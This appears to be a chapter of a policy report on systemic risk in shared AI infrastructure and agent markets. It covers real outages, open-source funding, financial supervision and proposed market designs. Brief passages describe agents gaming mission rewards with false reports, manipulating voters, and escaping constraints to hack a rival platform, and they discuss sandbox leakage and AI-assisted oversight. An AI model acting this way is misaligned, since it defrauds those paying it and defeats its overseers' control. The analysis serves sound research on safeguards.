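An owner who knows about these risks may still do little about them. Suppose a forecaster can keep a second, independent provider ready for $3,000 a year. This would save the forecaster an average of $2,000 a year in losses from outages and save other firms another $2,000. The backup would prevent more in losses than it costs, but buying it would leave the forecaster $1,000 a year worse off, so it doesn't. The other firms could pay the forecaster between $1,000 and $2,000 a year to buy the backup, but they may free-ride, like the residents near the polluting factory, or not know that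 they depend on the forecaster.

A short horizon lowers the forecaster's figure further. If the bill is due now and the savings arrive a year later, a discount factor of 0.95 reduces the $2,000 to $1,900. If a manager counts only results during their own tenure and has a 50 per cent chance of losing the job before the savings arrive, they value them at $950.

Rare outages make this worse. If the forecaster's $2,000 comes from a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing $100,000, a manager who stays for ten years has an 82 per cent chance of never needing the backup. A rival that saves the $3,000 will look better run for most of that time.

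Nagaraj and Lee find the same problem when failures spread through a network. In their model, each firm invests enough to prevent harm that comes back to it but ignores harm that it passes on. The gap between what it spends and what it should spend grows with the number of firms it can reach. When contagion is weak, the gap for a firm with 40 outgoing links is about four times that for a firm with ten. Trust between the firms wouldn't help, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Nagaraj and Lee suggest a compulsory minimum investment that rises with a firm's position in the network.

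A rule that only requires a second supplier could waste money. If the forecaster's backup used the same cloud and prevented only half of the outages, it would cost $3,000 and save everyone together only $2,000. Backup providers can also run out of room. If 1,000 agents each fail independently 1 per cent of the time, a provider with space for 25 can almost always take in those that fail, but if their shared cloud fails, all 1,000 will need a backup at once and the provider will have room for only 25 of them.

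### Who maintains free software

The bottom layer depends on people whom most users never pay. Suppose a security fix takes $5,000 worth of a maintainer's time and saves 10,000 firms $10 each. The fix is worth $100,000 in total, but no firm would pay more than $10 for it. Upkeep of this kind is a public good, since each firm gets the fix whether it pays or not.

Some projects still attract a lot of money. Help Net Security reports that the Linux Foundation brought in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, brought in $2.4 million. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that 16 per cent had lost their main developers. New developers revived 128 of them, but the other 187 did not recover.

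Many maintainers benefit indirectly when programmers read their package's documentation, because a reader may discover a paid version, hire the author or report a bug. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when coding agents choose and install packages instead of programmers. The package gets as many users as before, but fewer visit its website, and some never learn that they are using it.

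In the model, coding agents also make software cheaper to develop, which encourages people to start projects. If agents account for 70 per cent of use, development costs fall by about 12 per cent. This saving would offset a fall of about 11 per cent in maintainers' earnings per user. But if maintainers earn only from people who use their packages directly, their earnings per user fall by 70 per cent, and the number of shared packages then falls by the same proportion. With one set of the paper's preferred values, its formulas imply that users end up about 36 per cent worse off, even though agents have made each package easier to use.

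The result depends heavily on how maintainers earn money. Koren and colleagues calculate that open source could keep attracting as many new projects as before if 84 per cent of its income came from sources that don't depend on how people use it, such as grants and company contracts. They also find that open source gains if developers use AI to write packages while users still visit the projects directly, but they expect this stage to be temporary.

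Tailwind, which makes a popular tool for styling websites, fits the pessimistic case. Its founder reported that visits to its documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and its revenue by nearly 80 per cent, even though more people than ever were using the tool. ITPro's *Will AI ring the death knell for open source?* reports that the company cut its development team from four people to one in January 2026. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, told ITPro that she was sceptical of Tailwind's business plan and that other projects were coping better.

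AI also adds to maintainers' work. The maintainers of curl, for example, have had to deal with worthless AI-generated security reports. ITPro reports that Jazzband, a group that jointly maintained Python packages, closed after a flood of AI-generated contributions made its open membership policy unworkable.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined 13,360 AI sessions in 1,356 open-source projects. After adopting AI, projects generally gained contributors and relied less on a few people, while code quality held steady. But the projects that used AI most were small and young, so the study offers little evidence about packages that thousands of others depend on.

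Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes how agents took over tedious work on his 15-year-old WordPress plugin, to which he had made only seven changes in 2023. He still reads every change, but says this now takes minutes instead of evenings. This is only one project, but it shows that the technology that reduces a maintainer's income can also reduce their work. Koren and colleagues include cheaper development in their model but treat the cost of releasing and maintaining a package as fixed. If agents lowered that cost too, fewer projects would disappear than the model predicts.

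Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies pay maintainers according to how much agents use their packages, as Spotify pays musicians. If agents accounted for 70 per cent of use and maintainers had no other income, each agent user would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much money as a direct user to keep the number of new projects from falling. AI companies already measure much of this use. But if they paid by the download, someone could publish a useless package and have a thousand agents install it, so the scheme would need checks against false use.

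### When sharing is worth the risk

Shared infrastructure also brings large benefits. One is that a thousand firms can split the cost of a system that none could afford alone. TechTarget cites an estimate by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source didn't exist.

Common standards save work too. If 100 agents each used a different protocol, they would need up to 4,950 translators, one for every pair. With a common protocol, each agent needs only one connection. A common protocol also makes it easier to replace a supplier that fails, which can reduce dependence on any single company.

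Sharing code can improve security because one repair protects every user. Help Net Security reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. But a flaw in shared code gives attackers more targets, and a repair can take time to reach every user. An application may contain a package that contains the flawed one, and each needs a new release in turn.

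Suppose 1,000 agents can either run their own systems, each of which fails 1 per cent of the time, or share a better one that fails 0.1 per cent of the time. On average, ten agents are down at any moment if they run their own systems, and one if they share. Sharing is therefore better unless losing all 1,000 at once does more than ten times as much harm as losing them separately. A shared failure probably wouldn't do that much harm to bakery forecasts, since bakers can guess for a day. It might if the agents handle payments, because no other payment system would be working to take over.

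Agents can get many of the benefits of a common standard without all using the same program. On Ethereum, several independent teams write software that follows the same rules, so a bug in one program need not stop the whole network if operators are spread across the different programs. An operator that signs conflicting blocks also loses more of its deposit if many others do so at around the same time, which gives each operator a reason to avoid the most widely used software.

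## Outages, concentration and the oversight of shared infrastructure

An Ethereum operator can find out which software other operators use and choose something less common, but a cloud customer usually has no figures on what other customers use. Several outages in 2025 and 2026 exposed dependencies that customers had not planned for.

### Amazon's missing address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from data centres around the world. Late on 19 October 2025, computers could no longer look up the address of its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. Many other AWS services store their records in DynamoDB, so they began to fail too.

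AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the software that keeps such addresses up to date. One program writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Another puts the plans into effect, and AWS runs three independent copies of it in separate locations. One copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but before it finished, another copy applied a much later plan. The slow copy replaced that plan with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the address record empty. Running three copies protected AWS if one stopped, but it also allowed two working copies to interfere with each other.

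Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but customers had trouble for almost twelve hours more. The system that starts new virtual servers had lost its connections to its physical machines because it needed DynamoDB to maintain them. It tried to reconnect to all the machines at once, but its attempts timed out before it could finish, so it kept starting again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, a backlog of network settings made healthy equipment fail its automatic checks, and a safeguard took some of that equipment out of service.

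The failure also reached customers who kept nothing in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, users in every region who signed in through AWS's identity system could not run queries on Redshift, a data analysis service, because a defect made Redshift look them up in Northern Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because it was designed to handle a component that didn't respond, not one that returned wrong data.

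The AI search company Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS. But virtual servers that were already running kept working, and customers who had paid for copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare delivers web pages from data centres near the reader and filters out attacks. Its network serves about 20 per cent of the world's websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). The network failed on 18 November 2025.

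One of Cloudflare's tools estimates whether each request comes from a bot, using a file that normally lists about 60 features (Cloudflare, 2025). That morning, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates and pushed it past the tool's limit of 200, which crashed the software that handles traffic. A new file went out every five minutes, and at first some were good and some bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic returned after about three hours, and everything worked again after nearly six.

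Websites on an older version of the software stayed up, but every request got a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also turned away ordinary visitors. Most customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Customers who wanted to send visitors by another route may have needed that panel to do it.

ChatGPT's website was among those affected. OpenAI (2025) blames an unnamed outside network provider for the errors, whose timing matches that of Cloudflare's outage. OpenAI's phone apps and its API, the interface through which other programs use its models, kept working. An agent that called the models directly could therefore continue while people who used ChatGPT in a browser could not. Because customers may reach a company's service by different routes, counting them does not show how many would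 have to stop work in a particular outage.

### Outages that reached agents

OpenAI's API failed on 23 July 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), a maintenance failure at an infrastructure supplier disrupted traffic to and from one region. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against malicious traffic then disrupted the network again. BTW Media noted during the incident that OpenAI had not named the supplier. Without the name, a customer could not check whether its backup service depended on the same company.

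ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Outages at any one of them are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue, OpenAI cited a routing error that lasted about half an hour, and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, cited an outage at its Memphis data centre.

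Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceXAI, which apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for an outage in Memphis. But Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not said whether that outage caused its own. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found no outage that day at AWS, Microsoft's cloud or Google's, and Cloudflare said its services were normal. Some users suspected that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but this doesn't match OpenAI's explanation.

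If each service were down 1 per cent of the time, in independent outages of three hours, all three would be down together about once every 114 years. Pure coincidence therefore looks unlikely. However, outages may overlap more often without any shared component, for example if they tend to happen on busy US mornings.

The coding tool Cursor uses models from several companies but still had problems the same morning, which it blamed on Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A firm that kept Grok as its standby for Claude would have lost both, whatever the cause.

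A longer outage in November 2026 cut agents off from their tools. Most Microsoft 365 users could not open their mailboxes for almost 24 hours from 12 November. OpenAI and Anthropic offer connectors that let their models read a customer's Microsoft email and calendar, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that both connectors returned errors. The models still worked, but an agent that took orders by email could not read those orders.

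ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports Microsoft's explanation that a software fix installed in July contained a hidden defect, which made heavily loaded servers stop responding. The defect caused no trouble for more than three months. Then Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved its traffic onto the same servers while nearly 14 per cent of them were out of service for another reason. As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to those still working. With 14 per cent of servers out, each remaining server carries about 16 per cent more traffic than usual, and with half out, each carries twice as much as usual. More than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours.

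Automatic safeguards made the outages worse at AWS, at OpenAI's supplier and at Microsoft. Agents could add to such outages by retrying failed requests. Programmers usually make software wait longer after each failure so that it does not overload a recovering service. But an agent that retries sooner may get served sooner, so each owner has a reason to ignore this rule. Everyone else then waits longer, as with other kinds of congestion.

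Retries can also cause trouble after the service returns. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again* describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital's purchasing agent cannot tell whether its last order went through. If it orders again, the hospital may buy everything twice. Suppliers can prevent this by asking for a unique number with every order and rejecting repeated numbers. After the Microsoft outage, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, checked its online services and reopened them one at a time.

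The Microsoft outage also harmed people who had not chosen the supplier. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports cancelled operations and disrupted cancer referrals in Britain's health service, and cites an estimate of about $7 billion in total losses. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites another firm's estimate of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. If both estimates are right, insurance covers at most about 7 per cent of the losses.

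Large outages may be getting more common. Financial Express also cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, compared with 44 in the previous six years, or about seven a year. Better recording may explain part of the rise.

### How concentrated the market is

The research firm Synergy estimated that AWS took 29 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Spending on models is more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that 40 per cent of companies' spending on model APIs in 2025 went to Anthropic, 27 per cent to OpenAI and 21 per cent to Google. These shares are consistent with Trout and colleagues' figure for deployments.

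These shares don't show how the layers overlap. Google sells its own models and also rents computing power to Anthropic. A customer that buys Gemini from Google and Claude from Anthropic uses models from two developers, but both models might run in Google's data centres.

Popular agent software is another shared dependency. In a survey of 906 developers, 71 per cent of those who regularly used coding agents used Claude Code, according to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* (2026). This suggests that a fault in one tool could enter many programs at once, although the figure isn't a market share because developers can use several tools.

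Market shares can also overstate the danger. A large provider runs many data centres and several models, which don't always fail together. On 3 September, most Claude models recovered before some of the more advanced ones, so customers could have switched to another Claude model. Anthropic also gets infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it has alternatives if one supplier fails. Marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock offer models from several developers under one contract. This makes it easier to replace a model, but all the choices then depend on Amazon.

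### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Switching models helps in an outage, but the new model may give the same wrong answer as the old one. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree 33 per cent of the time.

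Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, but the errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

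This weakens a common safety check, in which a buyer accepts an answer only if two models agree. When both models are wrong, the check would miss the error 60 per cent of the time rather than 33 per cent.

Some of the agreement may be harmless. A question can have one tempting wrong answer that careful people would choose too. If the official answer is wrong, two models that appear to share a mistake may both be right. Exam questions also differ from trading, where agents see different information and have different goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, describes the evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems as limited. None of the outages described here began with many agents making the same bad decision.

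### How financial supervisors oversee providers

Financial regulators already have rules for suppliers that many firms share. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and plan how they would leave an important supplier. They must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. Shelby points out that these duties also cover any AI system that supports a financial service.

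The three European financial supervisory authorities use the registers to identify critical providers. They consider how many important institutions rely on a provider for critical work and how hard that provider would be to replace. Their first list, published on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage, named 19 providers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic.

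The UK has a similar system, the critical third parties regime. The Treasury designates providers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and two other regulators then supervise the services those providers sell to financial firms.

| | EU, under DORA | UK, under the critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Designated providers | 19 on the first list, in November 2025 | None by January 2026 |
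| What they must do | Supply information, admit inspectors and respond to recommendations within 60 days | Map and test their important services, report serious incidents and assess themselves every year |
| What supervisors can do | Recommend changes; fine a provider that withholds information or refuses an inspection | Order a provider to act or to stop doing something; commission expert reviews; criticise it publicly |
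| Last resort | National authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of a service | Regulators can restrict or ban the provider's sales to financial firms |

EU fines can reach 1 per cent of a provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to comply, for up to six months. For a company with yearly sales of $100 billion, that is about $2.7 million a day. But a provider may reject a recommendation if it explains why. The last resort, making banks leave the provider, is also hard to use against a large cloud company, because a bank's rushed move away from AWS could disrupt its customers as much as the outage the supervisors feared.

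In January 2026, a year after the UK rules took effect, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the lack of designations. When Shelby wrote in July, the UK had still not designated the major AI and cloud providers, though commentators expected it to.

Microsoft had been on the EU list for almost a year when its November outage delayed some trading and halted a European bond repurchase. Supervisors could not have been expected to find one hidden defect in a software fix, but they can demand a full account of the outage and check the repairs.

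### The Bank of England's view of agents

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the whole financial system. CNA quotes its April 2026 assessment that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The committee added that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly", and asked regulators to do more work on agents in financial markets. In May, the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience. Shelby says the statement reinforced what regulators already expected of firms.

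The CNA commentary argues that the committee is watching the wrong traders. Its writer, a hydrologist who had never traded, built an automated trading system with Claude Code in six days and has no duty to report it to anyone. If thousands of people do the same with a few similar models, their systems might all misread the same ambiguous budget and sell a country's bonds at once. The scenario is hypothetical, and most of the figures supporting it come from prediction markets, which are far smaller than bond markets.

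He proposes that every automated trading system be registered, that AI companies disclose how much people use their models for trading, and that exchanges pause when too many orders come from agents built on the same model. The pauses would need careful design, because agents may all be selling in response to bad news that is true, and a pause would then only delay a correct price. An exchange also can't see which model produced an order unless the trader reveals it.

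### What maps, reports and tests can find

A dependency map lists each service's suppliers and the companies that supply them. A supervisor that collects every firm's map can see how many firms share a supplier. Shelby suggests that firms then rank each AI system by how important it is and how easily they could replace it. An agent that approves payments and has no substitute needs attention before one that drafts internal memos.

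Dependency maps are less useful several layers down the supply chain. Redshift's reliance on Northern Virginia came from a defect, so it is unlikely to have appeared on a customer's map. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody in an AI supply chain sees all of it. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and customers don't know about those weaknesses. Companies also keep some risks confidential, and other risks appear only when several products work together. Reed and colleagues would therefore extend regulation to firms further up the chain. Microsoft, which such rules could affect, helped fund their research.

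UK financial rules also require firms to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption an important service can suffer before the harm becomes unacceptable. A time limit on outages would miss the silent degradation that Shelby describes, because a model can give worse answers without going down. Shelby would also set a minimum accuracy. For example, a lender might treat the service as failed if more than 5 per cent of approved borrowers default, compared with the usual 3 per cent. But defaults take months to appear, so the lender would also have to watch for unusual applicants.

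Incident reports can help other companies avoid the same mistake. AWS's report described the fault in enough detail for engineers elsewhere to look for it in their own systems. Anthropic's explanation in September, an "infrastructure issue", was too vague for other companies to learn from. Trout and colleagues want the US government to make companies disclose severe AI incidents. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous system for other reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Pilots can use that system to report a near miss, which would otherwise go unrecorded.

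Tests can find problems before they cause an outage, but only if the tests resemble real use. Microsoft's tests missed the July defect because they used different traffic and machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was less severe. Testing on live systems is more realistic but may cause an outage.

Some problems appear only when many firms are tested together. Suppose ten banks each plan to move their agents to the same standby provider, which has room for only three banks. Each bank would pass a test on its own, but if supervisors told all ten to move on the same morning, seven would have no standby. A joint test could also show whether agents flood a recovering service with retries or repeat their unfinished orders.

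DORA and the UK regime are meant to protect finance, so they don't cover a bakery's agent and its forecaster, or the hospitals and courts that Microsoft's outage disrupted. These users may still benefit when supervisors make a cloud company fix a fault that affects all its customers. The EU's broader cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers cloud providers, data centres and hospitals, and requires them to manage security risks and report serious incidents. But unlike DORA, it did not create an EU-level overseer for critical suppliers. A supplier that matters a lot to online agent markets but little to banks could therefore escape the closest supervision.

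### What diversity costs

Regulators could also require important services to have a substitute model ready. This can be expensive even if the second model costs no more to run. Instructions that work well with one model may fail with another, so the service's owner has to test every change twice. The second model may also be worse at the job, and each extra supplier is another company whose security the owner must trust.

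Suppose a market has 1,000 agents that all use the best model, which fails for a day once every two years. Each failure costs the market $400,000, which averages $200,000 a year. Moving half of the agents to a second model, which fails independently and just as often, would cost their owners $40,000 a year in extra testing and mistakes.

If losing 500 agents does half as much harm as losing 1,000, the move saves nothing, because each failure costs $200,000 but failures happen twice as often. Diversity is worth the extra cost if the remaining agents can take over much of the work. For example, if losing 500 agents costs only $100,000, the average loss falls to $100,000 a year, and the market gains $60,000 after the extra costs.

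As with backup providers, most of the benefit goes to others, so no owner has much reason to pay the extra $80 a year for each agent that moves. A market operator could pay each of the 500 owners $100 a year to use the second model, for a total of $50,000, and the benefit to the market would still exceed the cost. But the operator would have to verify which model each agent was using, because an owner could collect the payment and keep using the popular one.

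## Proposals to design the whole agent market

Paying owners to use a second model reduces one risk in one market. Some researchers would go further and design a market for agents from the start, including rules for who may enter, what money agents use and how far their trades can affect the outside world.

### Who controls permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) classifies sandbox economies by origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if someone designed it and emergent if it developed as people adopted agents. Permeability is how closely the economy is connected to the human economy outside it. People can lose their savings when a permeable economy crashes, whereas losses in an impermeable one stay among the agents.

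The simulated shops in The Crash were intentional and impermeable. Anthropic's office market was also intentional, but it was permeable because employees exchanged real goods. Trade on x402 is closer to an emergent, permeable economy, since anyone can join and agents pay in digital dollars that their owners can exchange for ordinary ones. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast economy of this kind to appear by accident unless people change course.

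They also argue that no single actor controls how permeable an economy is. Suppose ten firms run agents in a sealed market, and each can connect its agents to its bank account. Connecting earns a firm an extra $30,000 a year, but it also gives a crash one more way to spread, which costs each of the ten firms an average of $4,000 a year. A firm gains $26,000 by connecting, whatever the others do, so all ten connect. Each then earns $30,000 and loses $40,000, a net loss of $10,000 a year. A firm that stays out can't prevent the others from connecting, and it still loses $36,000 a year because of them.

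### Auctions with equal budgets

In an ordinary auction, a rich user's agent can outbid a poor user's agent for something the poor user needs more. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a fairer auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same number of credits, which their agents would spend on shared resources such as computing time and data.

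Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits. A slot on a fast computer is worth 80 credits to Ana and 60 to Ben, while access to a data set is worth 40 to Ana and 70 to Ben. In second-price auctions, Ana's agent buys the slot for 60 and Ben's buys the data set for 40. Ana has a slot worth 80 to her and 40 credits left, or 120 in total. Ben's data set and his 60 remaining credits would be worth only 100 to her. Ben values his own result at 130 and Ana's at 100. Neither would swap, so the result passes Dworkin's envy test. If Ben had started with only 30 credits, Ana could have outbid him for both items, even though the data set is worth more to him.

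Agents with equal budgets can still differ in skill. Everyone in Anthropic's office market had $100, but the stronger model still got better prices. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that the auction ignores people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them. Free credits also give people a reason to register many times. The operator could prevent this by requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or vouching from verified users.

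The auction deals with one kind of externality, congestion, because an agent that takes a scarce slot pays what the slot was worth to the next bidder. It doesn't charge for harm to people outside the auction, and it does nothing about bidders who all depend on the same cloud. Its effect on short-termism depends on whether users can save their credits for an important need or the credits expire, which gives agents a reason to spend them at once.

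### Markets with a mission

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has argued that governments should steer markets towards large public goals, or missions. Tomašev and colleagues propose mission economies, in which a community would choose a goal democratically and the market would pay agents for progress towards it.

Such payments could correct both short-termism and externalities. In the earlier example, the timber owner had a discount rate of 10 per cent and cut down the trees for $100 because waiting a year was worth only $95.50. If a forest mission also paid $6 next year for trees still standing, waiting would be worth $100.90, and the owner would wait. The same payment could reflect the forest's benefits to neighbours, such as flood prevention. Missions offer less protection against shared failures. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that separate currencies for separate goals could stop trouble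 in one market from spreading to others, but separate currencies wouldn't help if they all ran on the same infrastructure.

Governments have tried mission-oriented policies without agents, and Tomašev and colleagues admit that in many areas these have not yet produced results. They cite Kirchherr and colleagues, who argue that missions oversimplify problems, rely too much on government direction, involve too few kinds of people, favour chosen industries and have unintended effects. Agents might also collect the reward without doing the work. For example, an agent paid for each standing tree might report trees that don't exist. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend supervised trials with narrow goals, such as managing a university's electricity or sharing water among farms in one district.

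### Four layers of protection

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. AGI is AI that can do any task people routinely do. One agent might find company reports, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Safety tests on each agent separately could miss what the group can do. The paper proposes four layers of protection.

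| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit what agents can do and make safe conduct pay | Controlled links to the outside, owner identities, charges for harm, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Tests of resistance to manipulation, a reliable off switch, a separate sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch problems that the rules missed | Maps of dependencies, trained human overseers, deliberate attacks on the market |
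| Regulation | Give outside authorities power over the market | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards |

Some of these measures are harder to apply to a group than to a single agent. An off switch, for example, must also stop any work the agent has passed to others. Other measures address market failures described earlier. Safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let those agents charge more. Monitors would look for components that many agents depend on. They also say rewards should favour stable long-term results over quick gains, but they don't work out how to calculate those rewards.

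Several layers give strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten and their failures are independent, all four miss only one event in 10,000. If a flaw in a shared model makes them all fail together in 2 per cent of events, they miss about 200 times as many. The paper states that its argument depends on largely uncorrelated failures.

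### The trouble with a sealed market

Tomašev and colleagues would start by insulating the agent market from the open internet, financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, messages and running code before they affected the real world.

Sealing the market completely would give the most protection, but it would also remove the reason for having one. If agents find faster routes for a city's delivery vans but the routes never leave the sandbox, no parcel arrives sooner. *Virtual Agent Economies* states that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this conflict the leakage problem, because every channel through which agents do useful work is also one through which they might do harm. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim to have solved it, but they would start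 with narrow uses and test different designs.

Limiting what a market can send out can reduce the danger. The van market could send only a list of streets, which ordinary software would check against speed limits and road closures. A separate currency can also help. If owners can convert at most $10,000 of credits into dollars each day, a sudden crash can't move much money through the exchange, although the credits people hold can still lose value.

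Human checks are harder to maintain as trade grows. If agents propose 100,000 outside actions a day and each check takes a minute, the market needs more than 200 people working eight-hour days. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that AI overseers check everything first, automated judges freeze suspicious transactions, and people see only the hardest cases. If one action in a thousand reaches a person, a single reviewer can spend nearly five minutes on each, but depends on the AI overseers to choose the right cases.

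Insulation can also fail. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may escape constraints that block its goal and do things that would be criminal if a person did them. They cite a July 2026 report in The Times that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform on its own.

### Identities with an owner behind them

Tomašev and colleagues propose using cryptography to tie each agent to its legal owner. The agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A register links the public key to a person or company whose identity the register's operator has verified.

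Agents could carry proof of good work from one market to another. A marketplace might sign a statement that an agent has completed 500 jobs, and a buyer elsewhere could check that nobody had altered it. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace that signed it. Agents could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A buyer's agent could prove that it can afford an item without revealing its full budget, which a seller might use to raise the price.

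*Virtual Agent Economies* also describes disposable identities for agents that exist for one short task. These need no registration, so a dishonest operator could use a new one for every fraud unless a registered owner had to vouch for each. A victim would then know whom to sue, but the market would still need deposits or insurance in case the owner couldn't pay.

### Voting on an agent's computing power

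Under these rules, an owner still decides whether to run its agent. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would give the people affected by an agent a say in that decision. Each verified person gets a budget of special credits. Supporters of the agent put credits into one pool, and opponents put theirs into another. If the contributions to a pool are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, its strength is

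*S* = (√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + …)²

In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 credits each, for a combined strength of 100, and one opponent gives 36 credits, for a strength of 36. The agent wins by 64 because more people back it, even though the opponent spent more than the supporters' combined 20 credits.

The agent's supporters need a larger lead over its opponents to start it than to keep it running. Suppose the agent needs a lead of 50 to start and 20 to continue. With a lead of 64, it starts. If one supporter drops out, the lead falls to 28 and the agent continues. If two drop out, the lead disappears and it stops. The gap between the two thresholds prevents small changes in support from switching the agent on and off. The supporters' pool must also reach a minimum strength, so an agent can't win just because nobody opposed it.

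A signed computing licence puts the decision into effect. It specifies which model may run, for how long and with how much computing power. The chip checks the signature without a network connection, and stops the agent when the period ends or the computing power runs out. More support brings more computing power, but only up to a safety ceiling that outside evaluators set and no vote can raise. Such hardware exists only in prototype.

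The deployer, the company that runs the agent, also posts a bond. If the agent causes verified harm, the bond goes to the opponents who suffered it. In return, the deployer's liability can't exceed the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence. The chip can prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the agent hurt anyone. Auditors or a court-like body would have to decide whether it did, and people could challenge their findings.

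This design lets third parties object before harm occurs, which an ordinary sale doesn't, but it also creates new weaknesses. The formula favors many small contributions over one large one, so fake accounts can greatly increase a vote's strength. One person who gives 20 credits produces a strength of 20, but twenty fake accounts that give one credit each produce 400. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system prevents fake accounts and collusion between voters. They regard the agent manipulating voters as the main unsolved problem.

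Frequent votes could also encourage short-termism. If an owner has a 20 per cent chance of losing the licence each period, the owner's effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.76. But an owner has a strong reason to protect a good record if it makes renewal likely.

Chandra and colleagues leave catastrophic or irreversible harm to the safety ceiling instead of the vote. Their design relies on correcting mistakes. Victims receive compensation, and voters see what an agent has done and can stop it at the next vote. None of this helps after an irreversible disaster. The vote also measures how many people want an agent and how strongly, which may have little to do with how likely it is to cause a disaster.

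The method works best when an agent serves a clearly defined community and its results are easy to check. Chandra and colleagues consider it well suited to agents that manage an electricity grid or shared scientific computers. They rule out weapons, personal assistants and general-purpose chatbots. They also rule out adversarial trading agents, because no group of people has a legitimate claim to vote on them. The design therefore can't govern most of the buyers and sellers in an agent market, though it might govern a shared service they rely on.

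### Who could enforce the rules

A well-designed safeguard does little if nobody has the power to apply it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three settings by the rules that agents share: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

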